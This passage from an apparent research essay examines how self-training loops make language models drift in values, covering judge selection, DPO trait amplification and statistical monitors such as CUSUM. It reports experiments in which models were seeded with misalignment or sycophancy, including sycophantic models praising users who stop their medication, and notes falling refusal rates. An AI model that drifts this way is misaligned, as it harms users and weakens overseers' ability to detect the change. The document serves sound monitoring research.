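The losses grew instead at a lower temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens more strongly. With independent seeds and a temperature of 0.7 rather than 1, StableLM-2-1.6B's diversity score fell from 0.991 to 0.986, then to 0.983, 0.973, 0.959, 0.945 and 0.916. No round lowered it by more than 0.03, but the total loss was 0.075. Repeating a shared seed made little difference at this temperature. A low temperature would explain a steady decline, because every round trains on text more predictable than the model's own probabilities imply. Larger samples wouldn't correct this.

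The other three models became incoherent within three rounds, and the diversity score failed to show it. The clearest case was Granite-3.3-2B with independent seeds:

| After round | Diversity score | Perplexity | Texts with a long run of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 104 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 386 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.999 | 669 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.996 | 319 | 93% |

By round 3 the model was mostly writing loops of brackets and punctuation. The diversity score stayed high because the texts still differed from one another. The damage was visible in perplexity only when compared with the starting model. A team that compared checkpoint 3 with checkpoint 2 would have seen perplexity fall by half and might have thought the model was recovering. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the diversity score rose from 0.933 to 0.992 as the model drifted into lists of words and switched between languages.

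### From text statistics to values

None of this research measured values. Xu, He and Cheng, like Suresh and colleagues, mostly studied the parameters of simple distributions. Liu and Han counted phrases and measured other properties of text. They ran most settings only once, on small models that continued Wikipedia text, with no judge to choose between answers.

The arithmetic of finite samples should apply to values to the extent that training reproduces the share of each kind of answer in the data. It may do so only loosely, because language models generalise from examples rather than copying their frequencies. Training on texts that contain no false claims might still make a model correct users less often, and the number of answers about false claims would then be a poor guide to the size of each step.

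The lesson about repeated conditions probably applies more widely, because self-training loops often reuse the same prompts, filters and sampling settings, and any of these could push a value in the same direction every round. In the *Break Step* experiments, reusing the training seed didn't cause a collapse by itself, so repetition alone isn't always harmful.

Seeds also complicate the use of repeated chains to separate drift from wandering. If ten chains from checkpoint 0 share one seed, they'll tend to move in the same direction, and the team could mistake an accident of the random draws for a lasting tendency of the loop. If each chain has its own seed but reuses it every round, different phrases will spread in different chains. If the team then averaged across chains, the spread of any one phrase would look like random wandering, even though each chain was being pushed steadily in one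 direction.

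## Selection and preference training as sources of steady drift

Most self-training loops use a judge to choose which of the model's answers become training data for the next round. Without a judge, the data are a random sample of those answers, and sampling errors mostly have no fixed direction. If the judge slightly prefers answers that leave a false claim uncorrected, those answers make up a larger share of the training data than of the model's output. Using the same judge in the next round shifts the data in the same direction again.

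### How a judge moves the average

Animal breeders have long predicted this kind of change. When they breed only from the heaviest animals, the gain in the next generation depends on how much the animals vary and how strongly weight is inherited. A similar rule applies to a model's candidate answers:

expected shift = spread × agreement.

The spread is the standard deviation of the value scores among the candidates for one prompt. The agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and those scores. A team would average both over all the prompts in a round.

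The rule follows from what a correlation means. If the relation is roughly linear, an answer that the judge rates one standard deviation above its pool's mean will have a value score that is, on average, above the pool's mean by the agreement times the spread. The full formula therefore has a third factor, i, which is the average number of standard deviations by which the judge rates the kept answers above the mean. With bell-curve ratings, keeping the best two of six makes i about 1, so the short rule can leave it out. Keeping only the best of six raises i to about 1.3, and keeping only the best of 64 raises it to about 2.3. A loop that samples more candidates per prompt can therefore drift faster with the same judge.

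Here is one pool of six answers to a false claim.

| Answer | Value score (1 = corrects the claim) | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 7 |
| F | 0 | 6 |

The judge keeps A and E. Two thirds of the answers in the pool correct the claim, but only half of the kept answers do, so the share falls by 0.17. With a spread of 0.47 and an agreement of −0.27, the rule gives a fall of 0.13. The rule is only approximate for a single pool, because two kept answers must average 0, 0.5 or 1.

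Over thousands of prompts, a much weaker preference would produce the steady loss in the example of the false claims. If all the claims are equally hard, the spread at a correction rate of 80% is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. An agreement of −0.025 then lowers the rate by one point per round. With that agreement, the judge rates answers that accept a false claim only about 0.06 standard deviations higher than answers that correct it, which nobody would notice by reading its decisions. (If the model always corrects some claims and never corrects others, the candidates for each prompt vary less, and the same fall requires a stronger preference.)

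In the equation d_t = μ + ε_t, μ comes from the judge's preference. It can change from round to round because the spread among candidates depends on the score. If the agreement stayed at −0.025, the correction rate would reach about 57% after 20 rounds rather than 60%, because the candidates become more mixed as the rate approaches 50%. Near 0% or 100%, the candidates hardly differ, so the judge has little to choose between. A chain that starts at 50% with an agreement of 0.2 would gain 10 points in the first round, then 9.8, 9.2, 8.1 and 6.7, with the gains shrinking even though no opposing force acts on the score. For the same reason, a judge can't promote a behaviour that never appears among the candidates.

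### A small test of the rule

In 2026 a researcher tested the rule in a five-week solo project. The researcher first trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, either to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round the model wrote six answers per prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative, and the two it preferred became SFT data. The researcher then used separate prompts to score the value from 0 to 1. For gambling, the score was the share of answers that chose the risky option. For code, it was how insecure the model's self-described coding habits were.

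The simplest prediction was that the next checkpoint would score the same as the average kept answer. Over 340 rounds, this prediction was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. The product of spread and agreement accounted for about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from their pool. Predictions of a run's final value from first-round measurements alone were off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

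On average, the runs were 0.31 away from their starting value after one round and 0.43 away after four, so nearly three quarters of the movement came in the first round. A comparison with the predecessor would have flagged steps that large immediately. The project therefore supports the mechanism but can't show that the rule holds for one-point shifts, which are far smaller than its average error of eight points.

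Much of the remaining error came from changes in the judge's agreement during a run. That agreement depends on which candidates the judge sees, and training keeps changing the candidates. In one set of runs that differed only in random seed, these changes sent some runs up and others down. A judging loop can therefore cause steady drift within each run even if the runs don't all drift in the same direction.

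Two experiments, one per factor, suggest that a team could intervene by changing either the spread among the candidates or the judge's preference. In the first, the candidates had become so uniform that the value no longer moved. Adding answers from the base model, the version before the value was trained in, restored the spread, and the judge's preference took effect again. In the second, a run with the base model as judge had climbed nearly to the top of the risk scale. Replacing that judge with one that always chose the least risky answer reversed the climb. All of this evidence comes from short loops with two models and two values, and the project didn't test DPO.

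### Imitation without a judge

Roe and colleagues tested what happens when a model imitates its own answers without a judge. They first seeded each model with a trait by training it on a small set of examples. The seven traits were mystical bliss, misalignment, hopelessness, a superstitious optimism they call "lucky", sycophancy, misanthropy and pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. They then ran restarting loops on the models' own answers. They counted a trait as amplified if any checkpoint from the fourth round on crossed their 15-point threshold, measured from the seeded model.

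Most traits stayed level or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait persisted for at least 20 rounds without growing. Traits rarely grew, and whether they did depended on tiny details. When the researchers seeded the lucky trait with 24 examples, it grew in some runs, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

The result was similar when the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers. The researchers ran 270 such chains across four models and three traits and found amplification in 12, or about 4%. The clearest cases were bliss and misalignment in Qwen3-32B, where each round used only 30 documents. With 50 documents per round, the traits held steady or faded.

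Samples this small produce large random steps, so some of the 12 cases may be chance, and repeats of the amplified SFT runs support that. Roe and colleagues reran several of these runs from the same seeded model with new random seeds, and only 43 of 170 repeats showed amplification again. When they also retrained the seeded model, the number fell to 1 of 170. The exception was hopelessness, which grew again in 20 of 30 standard repeats from the same seeded model. Some starting checkpoints apparently do tend to move in one direction, but this tendency didn't persist when the researchers repeated the seeding.

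The 4% counts only rises of at least 15 points, so it doesn't estimate how often smaller drifts occur. But the threshold applies to the highest of several noisy scores, so a run is more likely to cross it by chance. Many of the 12 prompts per trait were everyday questions, such as how to stay awake. Moving the answer to one question from one end of the scale to the other would change the average by about eight points. For the NVIDIA trait, the prompts measured general caution rather than opinions about the company.

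### Continued preference training

Roe and colleagues got different results when they replaced imitation with DPO and started each round from the previous round's checkpoint. In their main version, the preferred answers came from the latest checkpoint and the rejected ones from the original model. This setup simulates a company that keeps updating a model for users who always prefer the newest version. They tested four traits on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 40 to 160 preference pairs in each round after the first.

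The lucky trait grew in every setting with at least 80 pairs per round, and in some runs it rose to an extreme level. Bliss grew strongly and misanthropy moderately. Misalignment, the trait most directly relevant to safety, rose only very slightly, although Roe and colleagues think more data or more aggressive settings might change that. It is therefore the weakest evidence for the claim that DPO amplifies whatever a model starts with.

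| Training method | Restart from the original model | Continue from the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | Rare and fragile growth | Similar to restarting for hopelessness |
| Training on documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No growth in the one model tested |
| DPO | Almost no growth | Strong for lucky and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, very slight for misalignment |

Neither continuing nor DPO was enough to make traits grow reliably. Among the restarting DPO chains, the one partial exception used a constant learning rate and a much larger dataset. Its lucky score rose a little but stopped rising after the second round.

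SFT trains the model to match how often a trait appears in the training answers. If 30% of those answers express the trait, a perfect copy expresses it 30% of the time, and an imperfect one usually less. DPO instead pushes the model along the difference between the preferred and rejected answers, with no set level at which to stop. When the next round starts from the resulting model and compares it with the original again, the push continues in the same direction. Restarting from the original weights discards this progress, so each round has to cover the whole distance again.

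The rejected answers don't have to come from the original model. Roe and colleagues also took them from the checkpoint two rounds before the one in training, so that each round contrasted two neighbouring checkpoints, and the lucky trait still grew reliably. They expect the trait to grow whenever the newer checkpoint expresses more of it. They add that this difference may not appear in the trait score, because the first few checkpoints scored very close to the original model even in runs where the trait later grew.

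A team that compared each checkpoint with its predecessor would have seen almost no change in the early rounds, and might have concluded that the loop was safe for this trait. Even a comparison with checkpoint 0 would have shown little at that stage. But the pairs already contained a consistent difference, and later rounds built on it. A good result in round 2 or 3 is therefore weak evidence about round 10.

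Roe and colleagues also fixed the preference in advance by always favouring the newer model, so their experiments show what a consistent preference does but not how often judges have one. In a loop like that of Yuan and colleagues, the same model writes both answers in a pair and the judge chooses between them. The resulting signal could be faint. Under the selection rule, with a spread of 0.4, an agreement of −0.025 and a pair made from the best and worst of four answers, about 79% of the preferred answers and 81% of the rejected ones would correct the false claim. No experiment described here measures how far DPO would move a model given such a small difference.

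These results suggest that a model that only imitates itself usually doesn't drift steadily towards more of a trait, but repeated preference training that continues from the last checkpoint can cause such drift if the preferences consistently favour that trait. Roe and colleagues consider sycophancy a natural candidate for this kind of drift, since users may consistently prefer agreeable answers, although they didn't test that trait with DPO. They suggest limiting the number of DPO rounds that build on one another.

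### Whether a drifting model gives itself away

Roe and colleagues found that amplified traits usually came with worse text, which they see as some protection because a company would be unlikely to release such a model. In one SFT chain, the lucky model ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis. The misaligned document model produced short, repetitive insults.

The protection was weaker with DPO. GPT-4o-mini, which judged coherence, kept giving most of the amplified lucky models high scores. Their word choice at first became less predictable, so they weren't simply repeating one stock reply. In the case the researchers examined most closely, the damage showed in the average sentence length, which had collapsed by round 4. Some of the rare SFT chains that amplified sycophancy also stayed fluent on the surface. They praised users for plans such as stopping their medication, and their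 replies were repetitive but contained no obvious nonsense.

A practical loop might weaken the protection further. These chains had no judge to reject garbled answers. Adding such a judge might remove the incoherent examples and keep the fluent ones that express the trait.

Research on social and political bias also suggests that a value can change before general ability does. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested how well repeatedly trained models identified people's occupations from short biographies. One measure was the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between men and women in the rate of correct identifications. The gap stayed roughly between 11 and 13 in models trained on human-written text. In models trained on synthetic text, it generally grew over the rounds and reached about 14 to 20, depending on the method. It grew before scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge,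 fell significantly, so a team that watched only for falling ability would have noticed the bias late.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on political texts it had written. Holistic AI, the company behind the research, reports in a summary also titled *Bias Amplification* that the model became more politically skewed with each round, mostly to the right. Three countermeasures failed to stop this, even where they limited the loss of text quality. The researchers also traced the loss of quality and the growing bias to different groups of neurons, so a method that fixes one may not fix the other.

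The GPT-2 result conflicts with the idea that imitation is harmless. Roe and colleagues cite it as earlier evidence of amplification and present their own work as an extension to more traits and to larger, newer models, with SFT experiments on models of up to 70 billion parameters. But a political slant that a model already has, as in the GPT-2 study, may behave differently from the extreme personas that Roe and colleagues had just trained into their models. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory centered on the model's existing inclinations. It treats each round as a learner that combines its prior beliefs with the examples it receives, as in research on how human culture passes between generations. According to Roe and colleagues, the theory proves that biases in the prior must grow under these assumptions, and an experiment with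 DPO confirmed this for a preference about answer length.

### What the training data have to contain

Whether preference training moves a value depends heavily on the preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues followed Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through one pass of SFT and then one of preference training. SFT quickly set most of the values. The 0.38 rise in neutral answers on immigration, mentioned earlier, was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a collection of synthetic instructions, it hardly became more neutral, and its support for immigration rose by 0.15. The creators of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions in general, so data can move a value even when nobody chose the data for that purpose.

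The researchers described the changes from subsequent training on two popular preference datasets as minimal. DPO on one of them lowered the neutral score by 0.13 for abortion, 0.12 for immigration and 0.10 for climate change. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. "Minimal" seems to understate these changes, especially if several rounds repeated them.

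Bhatia and colleagues attribute the modest effect to a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same positions and differ mainly in style or tone. To test this, they had a large model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supporting answers as preferred, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the labels, the model moved only partway towards opposition, a stance it had rarely taken before. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalizes moving away from the starting model, had almost no effect in either direction.

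DPO reinforces a position more easily when the model already takes it often. In a continuing loop, this would tend to speed up the drift, because each round that made the position more common would make it easier to reinforce in the next. However, Bhatia and colleagues trained through the sequence only once, and another model wrote the preference pairs. In self-training, both answers come from the same checkpoint, so they tend to differ little in the values they express unless the judge has a preference.

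Training can enlarge a majority that already exists in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions that divide two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of answers that matched one group's majority view from 0% to 100%. On questions covered by the training data, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. When 70% of the data took one side, for instance, more than 70% of a model's answers typically did too. This happened with SFT alone and with sequences that added DPO or GRPO, and the effect was weakest when GRPO came last.

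In a loop, that effect would make the majority grow each time the model trained on its own answers, whereas traits stayed level or faded in the SFT chains of Roe and colleagues. The type of answer may be one reason for the difference. Liu and colleagues mostly had the models pick an option directly. When the models reasoned first, their answers roughly matched the shares in the data. Roe and colleagues used open-ended advice, which may leave less room for a small majority to take over. Liu and colleagues didn't run a loop, so their result doesn't measure drift.

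Their experiments also show why an accumulated change may be hard to reverse. They further trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different political leanings on new mixtures of opinion. A second round of SFT on nearly balanced data brought every version back to an even split. With DPO, balanced data left the models near where they started, and the most one-sided versions needed data with a clear majority for the other side to return to an even split. In some sequences with GRPO, no mixture restored the balance.

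A value score that has returned to its earlier level may not show that it ever changed. Liu and colleagues tried to change models' answers with methods such as prompt injection, which slips instructions into the model's input, and succeeded more often with models whose later training had reversed their initial leaning. Two checkpoints with the same value score can therefore differ in how easily their answers can be changed.

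Removing opinionated material from the training data wouldn't reliably stop a value from spreading either. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on a Llama model's answers to ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions, and the smaller models still acquired its leaning. If the same holds within a self-training loop, a judge that scores only mathematics could pass along a change in values that it doesn't measure.

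### Towards new values or back to the base model

How far a long drift could go depends on where it leads. Repeated training might move the model towards a consistent new set of values, in which case its value score could drift to the end of the scale. Or it might mostly wear away what post-training added, and the model would fall back towards its base model, the version before any fine-tuning. The base model's value score, which the team can measure in advance, would then limit the drift.

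Several results look like a return to earlier behaviour. Most traits in the restarting chains of Roe and colleagues faded towards the level of the original model. But this was likely anyway, because every round began with a fresh copy of that model and had to learn the trait again. The result is therefore weak evidence about a loop in which each round continues from the last model. The falls in refusal rates described above fit the idea of a return better, because post-training adds the refusal of harmful requests. A judge that happened to favour compliant answers could also explain them.

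The DPO chains are the best evidence for sustained movement in one direction. Bliss and luck rose far above the original model's level and in some runs kept rising until they reached an extreme. But the result was often an exaggerated version of one trait in short, repetitive sentences, rather than a worked-out set of values. The researchers had also chosen the direction when they seeded the model and labelled the pairs.

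When a judge chooses among the candidates, the outcome depends on its preferences, which can differ from what it would write itself. The loop could then return to the base model's behaviour on some values and move away from it on others. To find the cause of the drift, a team could score the base model, checkpoint 0 and the latest checkpoint on the same behaviours. If most of the scores have moved towards the base model's, post-training is probably wearing off. If the scores that moved are the ones that correlate with the judge's preferences, whether they moved towards the base model's or away from them, selection is the more likely cause.

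## Detecting the total change from the record of rounds

A team that has approved twenty rounds one at a time can still measure how far the model has moved in total if it kept the right records. If it kept only the scores, it can subtract the first from the last. If the judge changed between rounds and the team stored the model's answers, it can have one judge rescore them all. A saved copy of checkpoint 0 is the most useful record, because the team can test it on new prompts, including prompts about a behaviour that nobody scored at the time. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, so a team that can't store twenty checkpoints can probably still store the first.

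### Reused scores and repeated measurements

In the running example, the team tests each checkpoint on 1,000 new prompts, and the measured difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The error in the total depends on whether the team scores each checkpoint once or twice.

If it scores each checkpoint once and uses that score in both comparisons, an error in the score of checkpoint 7 cancels out of the sum. Over 20 rounds, only the errors in the scores of checkpoints 0 and 20 remain, so the standard error of the total is still 1.8 points.

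If the team instead tests both models afresh for every comparison, checkpoint 7 gets two scores with independent errors, which don't cancel. The variances of the 20 comparisons add up, so the standard error of the total is 1.8 × √20, or about 8 points. A measured fall of 20 points would then have a 95% margin of error of about 16 points, compared with 3.5 points for reused scores.

| How the team measures each round | Standard error of one change | Standard error of the summed changes after 20 rounds |
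|---|---|---|
| One score per checkpoint, reused | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Both checkpoints tested again, on separate new prompts | 1.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Both checkpoints tested again, on the same new prompts (correlation 0.75) | 0.9 points | 4.0 points |

Testing both checkpoints on the same new prompts halves the error of each comparison but still gives a worse total than reusing the scores. The team can avoid the problem in either of the last two rows by storing the scores as well as the differences. It can then subtract checkpoint 0's score directly from checkpoint 20's, which brings the standard error back to 1.8 points.

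### CUSUM, a running total with an alarm

A team usually wants to know about a drift before round 20. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small changes as they arrive. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps a running total S_t, which starts at zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k).

The method raises an alarm when the running total S_t exceeds a limit h. To detect a falling correction rate, the team sets x_t to the measured fall in round t, so a rise counts as negative. The allowance k is the fall the team ignores in each round, usually half the drift it wants to catch. With k = 0.5 points, a fall of 1 point per round adds half a point per round to S_t on average, while S_t tends to return to zero if the score isn't changing. The total can't go below zero, so a long run of good rounds doesn't offset later falls. A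 second running total, with the signs reversed, can detect rises.

This illustrative trace uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. The true score starts at 80% and falls one percentage point each round, and the measured scores include errors of a realistic size.

| Round | Measured score | Measured fall x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | | 0 |
| 1 | 80.4 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 77.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 78.5 | −1.1 | 0.9 |
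| 4 | 75.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 75.6 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 72.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 70.2 | 2.6 | 6.7 (alarm) |

No single change reaches the uncorrected threshold of 3.5 points, and three of the eight changes are increases. The running total still crosses the limit in round 8.

The trace also gives a rough estimate of the drift. S_t was last at zero in round 1, and the measured score has fallen by 10.2 points in the seven rounds since, or about 1.5 points per round, compared with a true drift of 1. Estimates made when an alarm sounds tend to be too high, because an alarm is more likely when the score was high by chance at the start of the count and low by chance at the end.

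### False alarms and delay

Raising h makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. This tradeoff is easy to calculate with reused scores, because S_t equals the largest fall from any earlier checkpoint to the current one, minus k for each round in between. Every such fall has a standard error of 1.8 points. Adding up each fall's chance of exceeding the limit by luck gives an upper bound on the chance of a false alarm.

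| Limit h | Chance of a false alarm in 20 rounds, at most | Round by which at least half of chains losing 1 point per round raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 20% | 8 |
| 5 points | 3% | 10 |
| 6 points | 0.4% | 12 |

These figures assume that a score without drift stays constant. If it wanders randomly, S_t will cross the limit more often. Those alarms reflect a real fall in the score, but they are no evidence that it will keep falling.

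CUSUM detects a drift that starts in round 1 no sooner than the test against checkpoint 0 described earlier, which would have raised its alarm in round 7 of the trace. CUSUM is more useful when a score rises and then falls. If the correction rate climbs from 80% to 90% over ten rounds and falls back to 80% over the next ten, a comparison of checkpoint 20 with checkpoint 0 shows no change, but S_t has reached about 5. Both methods use the same scores, so a team can run both.

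Manufacturers usually choose k and h from published tables of the average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares a CUSUM with k = ½ and h = 5, both in standard deviations, to a chart that raises an alarm only when a single observation is more than three standard deviations from the target.

| Shift in the average | Single-observation chart | CUSUM |
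|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 observations | 465 observations |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower to detect large shifts, so manufacturers often run both charts together. According to the chapter, starting the running total at h/2 instead of zero shortens the wait to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.4 and makes false alarms only a little more frequent. A team could do this when restarting a loop after a repair that may not have worked.

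The table applies fairly directly if a team retests both checkpoints on new prompts in every round, since the errors are then independent. With shared prompts, a fall of 1 point is a little over one standard error, and the alarm takes about 10 rounds. With separate prompts, the same fall is just over half a standard error, and the alarm takes more than 30 rounds on average, which is too long for a 20-round chain.

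The table doesn't apply directly to reused scores, because their shared errors give neighbouring differences a correlation of −0.5 if measurement error is the only source of variation. A team that followed it anyway would set k at 0.9 points and h at about 9. A drift of 1 point per round would then add only 0.1 points per round to S_t, even though k = 0.5 and h = 5 already keep false alarms rare. Real changes that resemble their neighbours would have the opposite effect, causing more false alarms than the table predicts. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) found that correlation can greatly change how these charts perform, even in a simple process that is pulled back towards a level and measured with random error. The safest way to choose h is to simulate many chains without drift, using the team's own measurement procedure, and count how often each limit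 gives a false alarm.

### Fitting a trend

CUSUM makes a decision after every round. To estimate how fast a score is changing, a team can fit a straight line to all the scores by least squares, the standard method of finding the line with the smallest squared errors. If the only scatter around the line is measurement error, the standard error of the slope is

1.26 / √(Σ(t − t̄)²),

where 1.26 points is the error of one score and t̄ is the average round number. For checkpoints 0 to 10, the sum is 110 and the standard error is 0.12 points per round, so a drift of 1 point per round stands out by more than eight standard errors.

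Using only the first and last scores would give a standard error of 0.18, so the middle scores add useful information without extra measurements. After five rounds, a single planned test of the slope has about 91% power to detect the 1-point drift, compared with 80% for a test of checkpoint 5 against checkpoint 0. In the eight-round trace, the fitted slope is −1.09 points per round (standard error 0.16), much closer to the true value than the estimate from the CUSUM alarm.

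The slope estimate is much less precise if the score also wanders. Suppose there is no drift, but each round adds a random real change with σ = 1 point. A large fall in round 2 lowers every later score as well, so the eleven scores are strongly correlated, and a line fitted to them will often slope downwards because of one or two early falls. The true standard error of the slope is then about 0.35 points per round. If the team still uses 0.12, about half of all chains with no drift will show a "significant" trend after 10 rounds, and about 70% will after 20.

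Longer records make this worse because the assumed error shrinks much faster than the true one. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a straight line accounts for about 44% of the variation in a random walk with no trend, however long the series is. The usual tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend, and a standard correction for correlated errors only partly fixed this. The deviations from the fitted line also seemed to move in cycles, but these were entirely a result of the fitting. A team that subtracted a fitted trend from its scores could therefore mistake random drift for a trend, then mistake these cycles for real patterns in the remaining variation.

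A significant slope is therefore good evidence that the score has moved, but it can't by itself separate drift from wandering.

### How many rounds it takes to tell drift from wandering

If the model lost 10 points over 20 rounds through random steps, the best forecast for the next 20 is no further change, though with a wide margin of error. If it lost them through steady drift, the team should expect to lose another 10. A larger sample of training answers can reduce the random steps, but it won't remove drift caused by a judge's preference.

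A test for drift works better on the per-round changes than on the scores, because in a random walk the changes are independent even though the scores aren't. After n rounds the drift adds up to nμ, and the wandering typically adds up to σ√n. For a 5% two-sided test with 80% power, the drift must be 2.8 times the wandering. Setting nμ = 2.8σ√n gives

n = (2.8σ/μ)².

| Drift compared with step noise | Rounds needed for 80% power |
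|---|---|
| μ = σ | 8 |
| μ = σ/2 | 32 |
| μ = σ/5 | 196 |
| μ = σ/10 | 784 |

The formula assumes that the team knows σ and measures every score exactly. If the team has to estimate σ from the same changes, it needs about 10 rounds instead of 8. Measurement error adds more rounds. With μ and σ both 1 point, the team would need about 11 rounds if it reused scores, but 33 if it tested both checkpoints again on separate prompts every time.

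Better measurement hardly helps a team detect a weak drift. With μ at 0.2 points and σ at 1 point, a team with error-free scores would still need 196 rounds, far more than any self-training experiment described so far has run. Over those rounds, the drift would move the score by about 39 points. A team therefore can't wait for proof of drift before acting, and it doesn't need to, because the total change may already be more than it would accept, whatever the cause.

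A simpler test, which needs no estimate of σ, is to count the rises and falls. If they are equally likely, at least 15 of 20 changes go in the same direction about 4% of the time. With exact scores, this test detects the drift 92% of the time when the drift equals the noise, but about 9% of the time when the drift is a fifth of the noise. Both tests assume that the changes are independent.

### The variance-ratio test

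A team can check that assumption by comparing how much the score varies over one round and over several. In a random walk, the variance of the change over q rounds is q times the variance of the change over one. The variance ratio is

VR(q) = variance of q-round changes / (q × variance of one-round changes).

The variance ratio is close to 1 if the steps are unrelated, above 1 if neighbouring steps tend to go the same way, and below 1 if they tend to cancel. For q = 2, it is roughly 1 plus the correlation between one step and the next.

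*Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) develops a test from this ratio and applies it to 1,216 weeks of American share prices. In an index that weighted all companies equally, successive weekly returns had a correlation of 30%, which corresponds to a two-week ratio of about 1.3. Chance would rarely produce a correlation above 6% over so many weeks, so Lo and MacKinlay rejected the random walk. The main version of their test allows the size of the steps to change over time, which would suit a loop whose rounds use different amounts of data.

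The test shows whether the formula for the number of rounds can be trusted. It doesn't detect steady drift, because Lo and MacKinlay's random walk includes an arbitrary constant drift and they measure variance around the average change. A model that loses an average of one point per round, with noise that is uncorrelated between rounds, has a ratio of 1, the same as a model that only wanders. A ratio well above 1 means that the total wanders further than σ√n, and a team that ignored this would too often mistake wandering for drift.

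Measurement error distorts the ratio when a team reuses scores. Suppose the real steps are an unbiased random walk with σ = 1 point. The variance of a measured one-round change is 1 + 3.2 = 4.2, where 3.2 is the square of the 1.8-point standard error. Over two rounds, the real variance doubles to 2 but the error variance stays at 3.2, for a total of 5.2. The ratio is 5.2/(2 × 4.2), or 0.62, which looks like a strong pull back towards the old level. Subtracting 3.2 from each variance restores the correct ratio of 1 on average. In a short record, the corrected ratio could still be far from 1, much as Ergon's fossil simulations sometimes gave negative variances.

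Twenty rounds are too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. Even with perfect scores, the two-round ratio would have a standard error of about 0.2.

### Repeating the chain with new seeds

A team can run several shorter chains from checkpoint 0 instead of waiting for one chain to run for 196 rounds. If each chain uses its own new seeds in every round, drift caused by the loop should move all the chains in the same direction, while random steps scatter their endpoints.

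Suppose five chains of 20 rounds end 17, 24, 15, 22 and 20 points below checkpoint 0. Their average fall is about 20 points and their standard deviation is about 4, so the drift is obvious. If they had ended at +5, −6, +2, −4 and +1 relative to checkpoint 0, the standard deviation would be similar but the average would be close to zero. A team that ran only one of those chains might have mistaken its change for a trend.

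The power to detect a constant drift depends only on the total number of rounds, so ten chains of 20 rounds have about the same power as one chain of 200, and they can run at the same time. Short chains are also more relevant if the team plans to stop after 20 rounds, because a drift may slow down or speed up later. However, five 20-round chains take five times as much training as one, and five endpoints give only a rough estimate of the spread. Without drift, all five would end on the same side of the start about 6% of the time.

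All the chains are compared with the same measured score for checkpoint 0. If that score is 1.3 points too high by chance, every chain's measured change will be 1.3 points too low, and averaging more chains won't remove the error. Testing checkpoint 0 on 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would reduce the score's standard error from about 1.3 points to 0.4. Because all the chains start from the same model, the experiment also can't show whether a different checkpoint 0 would drift differently under the same procedure.

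The average can stay near zero even when individual chains drift steadily, because a judging loop can push some runs up and others down, as the gambling experiments showed. The growth of the spread helps to distinguish this drift from random wandering. Between rounds 5 and 20, random wandering doubles the standard deviation of the scores across chains, whereas a separate steady drift in each chain quadruples it. A team can see this only if it has stored the scores from the middle of every chain.

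### SAHOO's choice of baseline

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system for models that repeatedly improve their own work. The system compares each cycle with the initial model rather than the previous cycle, so that large swings between neighbouring cycles can't hide a slow drift. Its Goal Drift Index combines differences from the initial answers in meaning, overall distribution, format and vocabulary. Meaning has the largest weight (0.38) and vocabulary the smallest (0.12). The process stops if a cycle's index exceeds 0.44.

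They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles per task. The index rose early and mostly levelled off between cycles 3 and 5, with averages of 0.32 to 0.35. The quality score rose from 0.67 to 0.80 for programming and from 0.69 to 0.81 for mathematics, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 for truthfulness.

This is weak evidence about repeated training. In each cycle, the researchers evaluate an answer, write the feedback into an improvement prompt and call the result the next model. They describe no update to the model's weights. Drift across revisions of an answer can disappear when the conversation ends, but a change in the weights carries over into every later use. The experiment also had no comparison group without the safeguards, so it can't show that the safeguards kept the index low.

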